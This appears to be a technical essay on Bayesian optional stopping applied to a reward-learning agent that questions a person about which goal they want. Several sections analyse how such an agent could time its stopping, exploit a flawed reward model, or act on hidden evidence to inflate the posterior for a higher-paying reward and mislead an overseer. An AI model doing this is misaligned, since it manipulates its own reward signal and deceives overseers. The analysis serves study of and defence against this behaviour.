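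Bayesians like to quote reassuring cases like the 0.99 row. Edwards, Lindman and Savage told psychologists in 1963 that someone who tries to drive the probability of a true hypothesis down to 0.01 will fail 99 times out of 100, however much data they collect. But the bound is just as correct in the 0.60 row, where it allows a determined agent to succeed up to two times in three. Calibration means that easy is false in 40% of all the runs that end at 0.6, as a probability of 0.6 implies. It does not guarantee a low error rate among the runs where easy is false.

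With more than two hypotheses, the bound depends on the combined prior odds of all the false ones. Fowlie's bound on the chance that the true hypothesis ends with a posterior of *r* or less is *r*/(1 − *r*) times those odds. If a reward learner starts with ten equally likely reward functions, the odds are 9 to 1. The chance that it ever drives the true function's posterior down to 0.01 is then at most 9/99, or about 9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for two equally likely functions.

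A false hypothesis may also cover many possible values. In Armitage's example, the question was whether some quantity is positive. Savage told the 1959 meeting that if it is negative, the chance of ever multiplying the odds for "positive" by ten is at most a tenth. This limit applies to the average chance over all the negative values, weighted by the prior, so it can hold even though a sampler is almost sure to succeed when the value is only just below zero. The running example doesn't have this complication, because "hard" fixes the probability of every answer.

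### Rouder's simulations

The psychologists who argued about this in 2014 mostly used simulations. Erica Yu and colleagues found that the distribution of Bayesian results looked irregular when researchers let the data decide when to stop, and concluded that such results could not be interpreted. Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, accepted the Bayesian interpretation but found that an experimenter could sometimes greatly improve the chance of getting the desired evidence. Rouder (2014) replied to both groups in *Optional stopping*. The question mattered to his own work because he and his colleagues had reanalysed other people's experiments without knowing their stopping rules.

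Rouder compared two hypotheses, one with no effect and the other with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. He simulated 20,000 experiments under each, which gave the hypotheses equal prior odds, and each experiment had ten observations. Then he picked out the experiments whose posterior odds were about 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect. If those odds are calibrated, about 3.5 times as many of these experiments should have come from the no-effect hypothesis as from the other. He found 3,072 from the no-effect hypothesis and 858 from the other, a ratio of 3.6.

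He then repeated the exercise with optional stopping. Each experiment ran until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or it had 25 observations. About 58 per cent reached 10 to 1. Unlike before, the odds formed large clumps near the two stopping points, which was the irregularity that had worried Yu and colleagues. But when Rouder compared the odds with the counts, they still matched to within simulation error. They also matched when he replaced the fixed effect of 0.4 with a new one drawn from a normal distribution for each experiment.

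In his view, the critics mistakenly fixed a hypothetical truth and asked how often each result would follow. A posterior instead describes how often each hypothesis is true among experiments with a given result. The running example has a figure of each kind. The agent stops on "easy" for 59 per cent of the people who want hard, and 60 per cent of the people for whom it stops on "easy" do want easy.

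Rouder even used p values to decide when to stop. In one simulation, the researcher kept sampling until p fell below 0.05 or the sample reached 25. The significance test's error rate rose from 5 per cent to about 11.5 per cent, while the posterior odds stayed accurate. A reader of Etz's blog post about the paper found this peculiar, because it seemed that a researcher could chase a significant p value and then make the result respectable by reporting Bayesian odds. Etz replied that the final odds will be worse the longer the researcher has to chase significance.

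Rouder's formula for the variable effect confirms this. A result that only just reaches p = 0.05 favours an effect by about 1.7 to 1 after 10 observations, but counts against an effect by more than 4 to 1 after 1,000.

Sanborn and Hills considered a harder case, in which neither hypothesis is true. Two experimenters flip a fair coin, but they consider only the hypotheses that it lands heads 75 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 25 per cent of the time. Each favours a different hypothesis and stops once the data support it by 10 to 1. With up to 100,000 flips, both are almost certain to reach that threshold. When the coin does land heads 75 per cent of the time, the experimenter who favours 25 per cent reaches it in fewer than a tenth of runs, as the bound requires.

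Rouder ran a similar simulation and didn't dispute the effect. He thought the odds between two badly wrong models were uninformative anyway, and that the remedy was to choose better models. This is a fair defence of Bayes' rule, but it is little help to someone who has to rely on the odds without knowing whether the models are good.

In a joint answer, *Reply to Rouder (2014)*, his critics Sanborn, Hills and colleagues (2014) conceded that the interpretation of the odds is correct under any stopping rule, and called the earlier claim that the odds are not interpretable an overstatement. But they still thought researchers should care how often a given result can occur, because journals publish strong evidence and researchers need publications. If everyone considered optional stopping safe, researchers would look for the situations where strong evidence is easiest to get, and psychology could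 fill up with findings that later studies refute.

Gelman (2014) thinks optional stopping causes trouble for Bayesians mainly when they combine Bayesian inference with a decision rule that isn't Bayesian, and he prefers to blame the decision rule. A journal that publishes every result that passes 10 to 1 uses such a rule. So does an agent that treats a probability of 0.6 as settling the matter, despite the 40 per cent chance of being wrong.

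But the exchange didn't end the argument. Seven years later, in *Worked-out examples of the adequacy of Bayesian optional stopping*, Tendeiro, Kiers and van Ravenzwaaij (2021) still remarked on how little agreement there was about the Bayesian case.

### What "handling optional stopping" can mean

Hendriksen and colleagues distinguish three guarantees that authors have in mind when they write that Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping.

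The posterior depends only on the recorded data, so it is the same under every stopping rule that could have produced them. Hendriksen and colleagues treat this as a basic requirement for anyone who has to interpret data without knowing why the experiment ended. The posterior also stays calibrated under optional stopping, as Rouder's simulations illustrated. Hendriksen and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Deng and colleagues with a proof, which they extend to more general cases.

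The remaining claim is about error rates when the null hypothesis is true. If the null hypothesis specifies a single value, the chance that the likelihood ratio against it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however the experimenter decides to stop. If it covers many possible values, this bound is guaranteed only on average over the prior, so the guarantee is called *semi-frequentist*. All three claims assume that the prior does not depend on the stopping rule, which rules out some default priors.

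Which guarantee matters depends on what is at stake. Hendriksen and colleagues think the first two may be enough for exploratory work. For a study like a clinical trial that decides whether a drug goes on sale, they expect most researchers to also want control over error rates, whatever the truth is, since few people fully believe their own priors.

The running example satisfies all three, but the error guarantee makes approval rare even for people who want the easy goal. If an overseer doesn't know the agent's stopping rule and wants to approve the easy goal for no more than 5 per cent of the people who want the hard one, the overseer must require a likelihood ratio of at least 20, which takes a lead of eight. Within nine questions, this can only happen if the first eight answers all name "easy", and people who want the easy goal answer that way 1.7 per cent of the time.

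An overseer who knows about the limit of nine questions can accept a lead of five. The agent can then reach that lead with only 3.4 per cent of the people who want hard and 26 per cent of those who want easy. If the limit were higher, the error rate at a lead of five would also be higher, but the posterior at that lead would still be 0.88.

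## When does the Bayesian guarantee fail?

The figures for 100,000 people came out right partly because the agent's prior of one half matched the share of people who wanted the easy reward. Suppose instead that only one person in five wants the easy reward, and the agent still starts at one half. The true odds before the first answer are then 1 to 4. A lead of one for "easy" raises them to 1.5 to 4, a probability of 27 per cent, but the agent's posterior is 60 per cent.

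Optional stopping doesn't cause this error, since an agent that asks a fixed number of questions and ends on the same lead is wrong by just as much. But the stopping rule does affect how many people end up with a misleading record. In this population, the suspect policy finishes with "easy" ahead 65 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent when the agent always asks nine questions.

### Learning the prior from past cases

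Companies have a similar problem with A/B tests, in which some users get the current version of a web page and others get a new one. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, show how much the reliability of a positive result depends on the share of changes that have an effect. If 30 per cent of changes have an effect, and a test detects 85 per cent of them and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of the rest, about 12 per cent of the positive results are false. If only 10 per cent have an effect, the same calculation gives 35 per cent.

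Their remedy is to fit the prior to at least 200 past experiments from the same programme. The fitted prior has two parts, a share of changes with no effect and a bell curve for the effects of the rest. But if a company kept records only of the changes that won, the prior will be too optimistic, however many records there are. The prior can also be wrong if the company pools very different kinds of experiments. A reward learner's developers could make the first mistake by saving only the conversations that ended in a completed task, since those would probably over-represent the easy goal.

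### Priors that nobody believes

Many statisticians have no such archive and use a default prior. De Heide and Grünwald think this undermines Rouder's reassurance to psychologists. His simulations drew the truth from the prior in every run, which makes sense for a researcher who believes the prior, but most researchers choose theirs at least partly for convenience.

A bet can test whether people believe the prior they use. Jeffreys' prior, a standard default for a coin of unknown bias, gives about ten times as much probability to an extreme coin (within one percentage point of always or never landing heads) as to a nearly fair one (within one percentage point of a 50% chance of heads). Someone who believed this should accept a bet that pays 11 cents if the coin is extreme and costs 100 cents if it is nearly fair. When de Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use the prior, most refused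 the bet.

So they tried a stricter check, *strong calibration*, which requires the odds to match the frequencies at each value the truth could reasonably have. Rouder's standard, which they call *prior calibration*, only requires the odds to match on average over the prior.

De Heide and Grünwald simulated experiments testing whether a new fertiliser changes the height of wheat that normally averages one metre. The default prior for the effect has such long tails that it gives the fertiliser more than a 1 in 20 chance of adding at least six metres. When they drew the effect from this prior, the odds were calibrated, with or without optional stopping. Then they fixed the new average at 1.3 metres, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and ran 20,000 experiments under each hypothesis. With ten observations per experiment, the odds were only slightly off. When they let each experiment stop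 at odds of 10 to 1 or after 25 observations, the odds in experiments that stopped early were much too high on average.

A calculation with Rouder's simpler model suggests why. In that model, the spread of the measurements is known, and the effect comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For the stated odds to reach 10 to 1 in favour of an effect after only five observations, the average observation has to be about 1.24 away from zero, in either direction. A large effect would often produce such an average, but an effect of 0.3 rarely does. If every effect that exists is 0.3, the correct odds for an experiment that stands at 10 to 1 after five observations are about 2.6 to 1. After 25 observations, the correct odds are about 12 to 1. A reader could learn to correct the stated odds if the sample size were fixed, but optional stopping mixes experiments of different lengths,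 so the same stated odds can need quite different corrections.

De Heide and Grünwald found a similar failure with yes-or-no data. They simulated surveys of 100 men and 100 women, testing whether the sexes vote differently. When the simulation included a difference, 45 per cent of men and 55 per cent of women preferred the Democrats. The stated odds roughly followed the observed odds when the sample size was fixed, but bore no relation to them under optional stopping. In a smaller version with different percentages, they also tried drawing the true percentages from the default prior, and this restored calibration.

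Some default priors have a more basic problem, which is that they depend on the study's design. Suppose a grower plans to use 40 pots with different doses of fertiliser but looks at the results after 23. A popular default prior for this kind of study depends on the doses, so the prior for 23 pots differs from the prior for 40. It isn't clear which one the grower should use, and nobody can check prior calibration without knowing which prior to draw the true parameter values from.

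A subjective Bayesian can reply that none of this applies to somebody whose prior matches their actual beliefs. De Heide and Grünwald accept that, but note that Savage himself thought people's probabilities were vague. Their simulations suggest that a small mistake in the prior matters more under optional stopping than with a fixed sample size, which should concern a subjectivist too.

The running example avoids most of these difficulties, because "easy" and "hard" each fix the probability of every answer. Only the prior of one half is open to question. A more realistic reward learner would also need priors for how accurate the person is and how much better one option is than another.

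### Probabilities that don't add up

The proof that an agent can't expect to raise its own probability relied on the probabilities of all possible answers adding up to 1. This can fail when there are infinitely many possible answers and the probabilities break countable additivity. For example, if a whole number is chosen so that every whole number is equally likely, each must have probability 0, because any larger value would make the total exceed 1. The individual probabilities then add up to 0, even though some number is certain to come up. Some Bayesians, including the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, have allowed such probabilities.

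In an example from the mathematician Lester Dubins, an agent gives easy and hard a probability of one half each and is about to see a whole number. If easy is true, the number is how many tosses a fair coin takes to land heads, so 1 has probability 1/2, 2 has probability 1/4, and so on. If hard is true, every whole number is equally likely. If the agent sees a 7, which has probability 1/128 under easy and 0 under hard, Bayes' rule makes easy certain. Any other number would also make easy certain. The agent therefore knows before it looks that it will become certain of easy, but it still gives easy a probability of only one half.

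Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld discussed the strange consequences in their 1996 paper on foregone conclusions. Suppose the agent can take a bet that pays £10 if hard is true and costs £6 if easy is true. At a probability of one half, the bet is worth £2 on average. But if the agent sees the number first, it will become certain that easy is true and turn the bet down. By its present probabilities, it should therefore pay up to £2 to avoid seeing free evidence.

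An agent with a finite list of candidate rewards and a finite number of possible records cannot get into this position. The risk arises with an *improper* prior, one whose total probability is infinite instead of 1. The usual example is the flat prior, which gives equal weight to every number on an infinite line.

Flat priors are common in A/B testing. Schultzberg and Frånberg consider a tester who starts with one and stops as soon as the new version has a 95 per cent probability of being better. With a flat prior, this means stopping when the difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors, so the tester is in effect repeating a significance test after every observation. If the two versions are identical, a tester who keeps going is certain to reach the 95 per cent threshold eventually, by the law of the iterated logarithm. A proper prior would change how often testers with limited time are misled,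 but would not by itself cap the error rate of this stopping rule. If that prior is a smooth curve, it gives zero probability to the versions being exactly identical, so calibration provides no protection in that case.

### An agent that predicts people better than its reward model does

So far, the agent has used the same probabilities to interpret the person's answers and to predict them. Suppose instead that the agent's *reward model* uses the answers to calculate a probability for easy, while the agent has a better way to predict what the person will say. The agent can then predict how that probability will change better than the reward model can.

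In a second 1996 paper, Kadane and his colleagues asked whether an onlooker could be certain that an investigator's probability for a hypothesis will rise. The two agree about how the data depend on the truth but have different priors. The onlooker can't be certain of such a rise if both sets of probabilities are countably additive and neither person rules out anything the other considers possible. Under these conditions, anything certain for the onlooker is also certain for the investigator, and she can't be certain that her own probability will rise.

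The onlooker may still expect it to rise on average. Let *p* be the reward model's current probability for easy, which will become *p*₊ if the next answer is "easy" and *p*₋ if it is "hard". The reward model gives the answer "easy" a probability of *m*, and the agent gives it a probability of *a*. Averaged with the reward model's own probabilities, the next value is *p*, as the martingale argument requires. Averaged with the agent's, it is

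$$a\,p_{+}+(1-a)\,p_{-}=p+(a-m)(p_{+}-p_{-})$$

The agent expects asking to raise *p* if it assigns the answer "easy" a higher probability than the reward model does, and to lower *p* if it assigns a lower one. So an agent that wants *p* to be high should ask in the first case and stop in the second.

An agent needs only a different prior from the reward model's to profit from choosing when to stop. Suppose half the people are beginners, 80 per cent of whom want easy, and half are experts, 20 per cent of whom do. The agent can tell the two groups apart but the reward model can't, so the model starts everyone at a probability of one half for easy, which is right on average. The agent asks the beginners all nine questions, which raises their average posterior for easy to 0.584, and asks the experts nothing, so theirs stays at 0.5. The overall average is then 0.542, although exactly half of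 the people want easy. Every answer is honest and the reward model interprets it correctly, but the agent questions only the group whose answers it expects to favour easy.

A wrong model of the answers gives the agent another opening. People may tend to say "easy" first for some unrelated reason, perhaps because the agent mentions it first. Suppose the first answer is "easy" 80 per cent of the time, whichever reward the person wants, and later answers are right 60 per cent of the time as before. The reward model assumes 60 per cent accuracy throughout. Before the first question, the agent therefore expects the posterior to become

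$$0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=0.56$$

instead of 0.5. Yet the first answer contains no information about what the person wants.

If that answer is "easy", the reward model moves to 0.6, but the agent knows that the two rewards are still equally likely. The agent therefore expects the next answer to be "easy" or "hard" with equal probability, which would move the posterior to 0.692 or back to 0.5. The average is 0.596, slightly below 0.6, so the agent gains by stopping at 0.6. If the first answer is "hard", the reward model moves to 0.4, which is too low. Further answers will tend to raise it, so the agent should keep asking.

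| Agent's rule | Average final posterior for easy |
|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0.500 |
| Always ask nine questions | 0.545 |
| Always ask one question | 0.560 |
| Suspect policy | 0.564 |
| Stop if the first answer is "easy", otherwise ask all nine | 0.565 |

The last rule is the best possible for this purpose, and the suspect policy nearly matches it. Under the suspect policy, the agent stops with "easy" ahead for 90 per cent of people. The reward model assigns each of them a 0.6 probability of wanting "easy", but only 52 per cent of them do.

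Stopping early on "easy" can work against the agent if the reward model makes a different mistake, such as ignoring that people repeat their errors. In the extreme case, the first answer is right 60 per cent of the time and the person gives the same answer to every later question. The reward model treats nine identical answers as nine separate pieces of evidence and ends at 0.97 or 0.03, when only 0.6 or 0.4 is justified. The suspect policy then backfires, because the agent stops after one "easy" but collects all nine repetitions of "hard", which gives an average posterior for easy of 0.31. An agent that instead keeps asking after "easy" and stops after "hard" raises the average to 0.69.

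If the answer model is bad enough, foregone conclusions become possible again. Suppose each answer has an 80 per cent chance of being "easy", regardless of what the person wants. The lead of "easy" then grows by an average of 0.6 per question. After nine questions the average posterior is 0.87, and with no limit on questions the agent is certain to reach any target short of 1.

All of these gains require the agent to plan with different probabilities from those its reward model uses. If both use the same wrong probabilities, the posterior may be badly calibrated, but the agent can't expect to raise it by choosing when to stop. This protection is only partial, because an agent that learns by trial and error doesn't need an explicit forecast of what people will say. If runs that stop after a first "easy" tend to score better, training will make such stops more common, even if nothing in the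 agent represents the reason.

### When the decision to stop is itself evidence

The stopping rule cancelled out of the posterior because the agent's decision depended only on the recorded answers. If it depends on anything else connected with what the person wants, the rule is informative. The overseer then has to treat the decision as further evidence:

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\frac{P(\text{answers}\mid\text{easy})}{P(\text{answers}\mid\text{hard})}\times\frac{P(\text{decisions}\mid\text{answers, easy})}{P(\text{decisions}\mid\text{answers, hard})}$$

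Here "decisions" means every choice to ask again or stop. Under a noninformative rule, the last fraction is 1.

A stopping rule can be informative for one person and not for another. In Gandenberger's example, a drug-company scientist who may have run a pilot study chooses a biased rule. Her choice tells her nothing new about the drug, because she already knows how any pilot went. The regulator doesn't know, so he can treat her choice as evidence against a good pilot result. A biased rule might lead him to disregard her data, and she would be unlikely to risk that if a pilot had gone well.

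Suppose that such a pilot goes badly 30 per cent of the time if the drug works and 80 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The choice of a biased rule is then 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, times as probable if the drug works as if it doesn't. If the prior odds are even and the reported results favour the drug by 4 to 1, a regulator who looks only at the results gives the drug a probability of 0.8 of working. Once he includes the choice of rule, the odds fall to 4 × 0.375 = 1.5, and the probability is 0.6. If he instead thinks that there is only an even chance of a pilot, and that without one she would have used the biased rule anyway, the ratio is 0.65/0.9, or about 0.72, and the probability is 0.74.

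If he knew that no hidden data had influenced her choice, the probability would stay at 0.8.

A reward learner could have the equivalent of a pilot study. Suppose the agent has read old messages from the person that never enter the record. The messages give a hint about the true reward, and the hint is right three times in four. The agent asks one question and hears "easy". If the hint also points to easy, the agent continues, because it expects more answers in favour of easy. If the hint points to hard, it stops while the record still favours easy.

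An overseer who sees only a single "easy" and applies Bayes' rule to it gets a probability of 0.6 that the person wants easy. But after that answer, the agent stops 25 per cent of the time if the person wants easy and 75 per cent of the time if the person wants hard, so stopping is evidence that the person wants hard. The correct odds of easy are therefore 1.5 × 0.25/0.75 = 0.5, a probability of one third. If the agent asks a second question instead, that choice raises the probability of easy to 0.82 before the person replies.

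Stopping can be informative even when the agent isn't scheming. The person may end the conversation, and people who want a simple job done might lose patience with questions sooner. An early end would then be evidence that the job is simple, and an overseer who ignored it would assign too low a probability to that possibility.

The overseer can make these corrections without seeing the old messages, but has to know how the agent uses them. If the agent had stopped when the hint pointed to easy and continued when it pointed to hard, the same one-answer record would justify 0.82 instead of one third. An overseer who doesn't know which policy the agent follows has to assign a probability to each, and the result depends heavily on those probabilities. Requiring the agent to include the hint in the record is simpler. The ordinary calculation then gives one third for a record of one "easy" answer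 and a hint of "hard", and the decision to stop adds no further information.

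## Does stopping early pay an agent judged by what the person really wants?

In an assistance game, the agent's score depends on what the person really wants. If the agent's prior and its model of the answers are both sound, it can't gain by stopping early unless asking questions itself lowers the score. This follows from a theorem about free evidence.

### Free evidence never makes a decision worse on average

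In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells Ayer's example of a bet on a horse named Eclipse. One person knows only that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse, and another knows much more about the race. Each can calculate the right probability given what they know, yet we would all rather bet using the second person's figure.

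The statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer in a three-page note in 1967. He proved that if evidence is free, the expected value of looking at it before deciding is at least as high as that of deciding straight away. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages he never published, and Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. Savage proved a version in 1954, and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer covered similar ground in a 1961 textbook that Good acknowledged.

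The proof rests on the fact that an agent that has heard an answer can still do whatever it would have done without it. Let *d* be something the agent might do, *R* a candidate reward function, *x* a possible answer, and *U*(*d*, *R*) the value of doing *d* if *R* is what the person wants. An agent that doesn't ask must choose one *d* for all cases, and the best it can expect is

$$\max_d \sum_x \sum_R P(R)\,P(x \mid R)\,U(d,R)$$

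The sum over *x* makes no difference here, because the probabilities of the answers add up to 1. An agent that asks can choose a different *d* after each answer, so it can expect

$$\sum_x \max_d \sum_R P(R)\,P(x \mid R)\,U(d,R)$$

Only the order of the maximum and the sum has changed. Choosing the best *d* separately for each answer gives a total at least as high as using the same *d* for all of them, and strictly higher unless some single *d* is best after every possible answer.

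In the running example, suppose success is worth 1 under either reward and work toward the wrong goal is worth 0. An agent that doesn't ask is right half the time, so its expected value is 0.5. If it asks one question and follows the answer, its expected value rises to 0.6.

There is also a way to see the theorem in a graph. If the agent's probability for easy is *p*, the best score it can expect by acting now is

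$$V(p)=\max(p,\,1-p)$$

The graph of this function is V-shaped, with its lowest point at *p* = 0.5. It is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. The posterior is a martingale, so its average after an answer equals its current value. The average of *V* after the answer therefore lies on a line between two points of the graph, at or directly above the current value of *V*. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reproduces a diagram from Ramsey's manuscript that shows the same thing with a smooth curve.

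So whenever the agent stops with free questions left, asking them would have raised its expected score or left it unchanged. No stopping rule can beat asking all nine. An agent that asks all nine and follows the majority picks the right reward 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 64.7 per cent for the suspect policy. Most of the loss comes from the half of runs in which the first answer is "easy". The agent then stops with a 60 per cent chance of being right, when eight more questions would have raised it to 73.3 per cent.

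### What the theorem assumes

True evidence can still mislead in a particular case. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Without more evidence, the person stays in. If they learn that it isn't raining, going out has an expected value of 10, so they go out, and if it is windy they end up with 6 instead of 8. The theorem shows only that the gains from helpful evidence outweigh such losses on average.

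The average also uses the agent's own probabilities, which can be wrong. Suppose the agent knows that 55 per cent of people want hard, but 80 per cent of people answer "easy" whatever they want. If the agent wrongly believes that answers are 60 per cent accurate, it expects a free question to raise its success rate from 55 to 60 per cent. It will follow the answer, and its success rate will fall to 47 per cent.

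Skyrms spells out some further assumptions. Gathering the evidence mustn't change the thing the agent is trying to find out. He recalls a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure. A person who hears the same question nine times might likewise change their mind. The agent must also be sure that it will use Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. (The proof needs countable additivity too, which is why the agent in Dubins's example would pay to avoid evidence.)

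The theorem also fails in *evidential decision theory*, where an agent judges each option by what choosing it would indicate about the world. Suppose an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Skyrms adds an offer of a free look inside. The agent expects that after looking it would take both, whatever it saw. Taking both would be a sign that the closed box is empty, so the agent turns down the look.

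A reward learner that follows ordinary expected utility theory has no such reason to avoid an answer. The proof also doesn't require the agent to be kind. *U* could be the agent's own profit, as long as that profit depends on what the agent does and what the person really wants, not on the answers themselves.

### When should a costly question go unasked?

Real questions take time and effort. The *value of information* of a question is how much its answer is expected to improve the decision that follows. An agent should stop when nothing it could still ask has enough value to justify the time and effort.

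Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, applied this idea to pregnant women deciding whether to have a test for Down's syndrome. The tests carry a risk of miscarriage, and women differ in how they weigh that risk against the other risks. Doctors commonly recommended testing to every woman over 35. The model had 108 possible outcomes, so asking each woman about all of them would have taken far too long.

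The program started with a prior based on the preferences of other women. It then asked the woman to choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble on a better or a worse one, and at each step it picked the question with the highest value of information. It stopped when its *expected loss* fell below a threshold. The expected loss is how much worse, on average, its current recommendation would be for the woman than the one it would make if it knew her preferences exactly.

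The researchers tested the program on recorded preferences from 51 women. It needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with a loose threshold, depending on the age they assumed for the mother, and 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter one. It usually overestimated its loss, so it tended not to stop too soon.

But stopping when expected loss falls below a threshold isn't quite the same as stopping when another question isn't worth asking. The agent in the running example has an average expected loss of 0.27 after nine questions, so with a threshold of 0.1 it would usually ask all nine, even if another question had no chance of changing its decision. Pettigrew says that someone who cares only about a particular decision should stop inquiring when no available evidence would change the choice, or when any that might isn't worth what it takes to gather.

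Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gave each question an explicit penalty and treated questioning as a sequence of choices between asking another question and making a final decision. He wanted to avoid a weakness of programs that consider only one question at a time, including the one that Chajewska and colleagues built.

In his example, a user strongly likes two neighbouring outcomes out of six arranged in a ring, but the system hasn't been told which two. It can gamble on any neighbouring pair, with an even chance of each outcome, or choose a safe option worth about 0.75. A gamble on the right pair is worth about 0.95. After the user confirms that they like one of the six, two pairs are still possible, and the best gamble is worth about 0.73. The safe option is still better, so the first question seems worthless, and a system that looks only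 one question ahead asks nothing, even though a second question would identify the pair.

The same problem arises in the running example. After one answer of "easy", the agent gives easy a probability of 0.6. A second "easy" wouldn't change its choice, and a "hard" would return the probability to 0.5, where easy is still as good a choice as hard. The next question alone therefore has no value, but the next two together raise the agent's chance of being right to 64.8 per cent. An agent that looked only one question ahead would stop after its first answer, however small the penalty for asking. It would do the same if that answer were "hard", so it stops early because it is short-sighted, not because it favours one answer.

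Now suppose the agent loses 0.01 for each question it asks. We can find the best stopping rule by working backwards from the last question. With one question left, the agent should ask it if the candidates are level, because the answer raises the chance of being right from 50 to 60 per cent. If one candidate leads by two, the last answer can't change the decision, so the agent should stop. We can use these results to work out what to do with two questions left, then three, and so on. The agent should stop when either candidate leads by three, or when one leads by two with only one question left.

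| Rule | Average number of questions | Picks the right reward | Expected score after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 50.0% | 0.500 |
| Always ask three | 3 | 64.8% | 0.618 |
| Suspect policy | 4.0 | 64.7% | 0.607 |
| Best rule at this cost | 6.0 | 72.5% | 0.665 |
| Always ask nine | 9 | 73.3% | 0.643 |

The best rule is a form of optional stopping. It saves the person three questions on average and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. It stops when further questions aren't worth asking, whichever candidate is ahead. The suspect policy stops too early when "easy" is ahead and often too late when "hard" is. As a result, it does slightly worse than always asking three questions, even though it asks almost four on average.

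### What happens when one reward is worth ten times as much

The symmetry disappears if we return to the original payoffs of 10 for easy and 1 for hard. At a probability of *p* for easy, the agent expects 10*p* from pursuing easy and 1 − *p* from pursuing hard. It should therefore pursue easy whenever

$$10p > 1-p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \tfrac{1}{11}\approx 0.091$$

The posterior probability that the person wants easy falls below 1/11 only if "hard" leads by at least six answers. If seven of the nine answers are "hard", the agent is 88 per cent sure the person wants hard, but it still expects 1.16 from pursuing easy and only 0.88 from pursuing hard.

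No set of five answers can change the decision, so the first five questions are worthless on their own. An agent that asks all nine switches to hard only if the person names hard in at least eight answers, which happens with 3.7 per cent of people. Without asking anything, the agent expects 5, because half of all people want easy. Nine free questions raise this to only about 5.016.

Good's theorem still holds, since 5.016 is more than 5, but almost any cost outweighs such a small gain. At 0.01 per question the agent asks nothing, whereas with equal rewards it still asked six questions on average at the same cost. Here it asks a question only if the cost is about 0.005 or less.

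The suspect policy looks much better by this measure. It scores about 5.015, nearly as much as asking nine questions, with fewer than half as many questions. The agent would have pursued easy after almost any other set of answers too, even though stopping at the first "easy" might look like arranging the evidence.

This outcome may still trouble the people who want hard. If the agent asks all nine questions, it pursues their goal only 7 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99 per cent for people who want easy. Its beliefs are perfectly calibrated and it counts what each person really wants, so it neglects people who want hard entirely because of the scale of the rewards. Following the majority of nine answers would serve both groups equally often, but it would lower the expected score to 4.03.

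### Does rescaling the rewards help?

One remedy is to rescale the rewards so that full success is worth 1 under each. The agent then has the equal payoffs shown in the earlier table and is willing to ask. But rescaling is right only if full success really is equally valuable in both cases.

In Savage's theory, as Torsell notes, a person's preferences fix their utility function only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, so observing their choices can't reveal its scale. If somebody wants the hard goal, multiplying all their utilities by ten changes none of their own choices. But it can change the choices of an agent that is unsure which utility function the person has, because the agent averages over the candidates. Decisions based on such averages are sensitive to how each utility function is represented. In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) used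 the basic axioms of decision theory to examine when these decisions make sense.

His 2002 paper had mentioned the difficulty only in a footnote, where he told "the disquieted reader" to think of utility as money. That gives everybody a common unit, but it assumes that a pound matters equally to everybody. Chajewska and colleagues valued the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0 for every woman. This also gives a common scale, but it assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally to all of them.

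Another weakness of scaling from worst to best is that the result depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose people who want the hard goal would also rate one blunder at −9, while people who want the easy goal wouldn't mind it. The hard reward now runs from −9 to 1. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it gives 0.9 to achieving nothing and 1 to full success, so success adds only 0.1. Under the easy reward, success still adds 1. Including the blunder therefore brings back the ten-to-one imbalance, even if the agent has no intention of committing it.

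A developer has to decide whether the numbers 10 and 1 reflect real stakes. They might, for example, if people who want easy would pay £10 for success and people who want hard would pay £1. Rescaling then lowers the average value of the agent's work from 5.016 to 4.03, even with nine free questions. But if the stakes are equal and 10 and 1 are just the units somebody used to write the two reward functions, then without rescaling the agent picks the right goal 53.3 per cent of the time instead of 73.3.

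### Rules that avoid comparing the rewards

Some systems choose questions without comparing what is at stake under different rewards. The robot that Bıyık and colleagues designed chooses questions by how much information their answers provide. In the running example, the first answer provides about 0.03 bits, whether success is worth 1 or 10. Montazeralghaem and colleagues removed items one at a time from a film viewer's complete profile and trained their model to ask for what was missing. Neither method makes an agent neglect the hard goal because it is worth less. But both can lead to questions whose answers wouldn't change what the agent does, such as one about favourite directors when the system would recommend the same film anyway.

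Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, use a test that depends on the decision but needs no common scale. The agent should act if some action is acceptable under every preference the person might have. An agent choosing a flat for a group needn't ask about an unsettled preference if the same flat is best either way. The agent should ask if each possible preference can be satisfied but no action suits them all. In their tests, GPT-6-Astra made the right kind of decision in 92.6 per cent of 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 failures, 303 came in tasks where it already had enough information to act.

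This test requires the agent in the running example to ask, because no action succeeds under both rewards. It doesn't determine when the agent should stop, though, because answers that are wrong four times in ten never rule out either reward.

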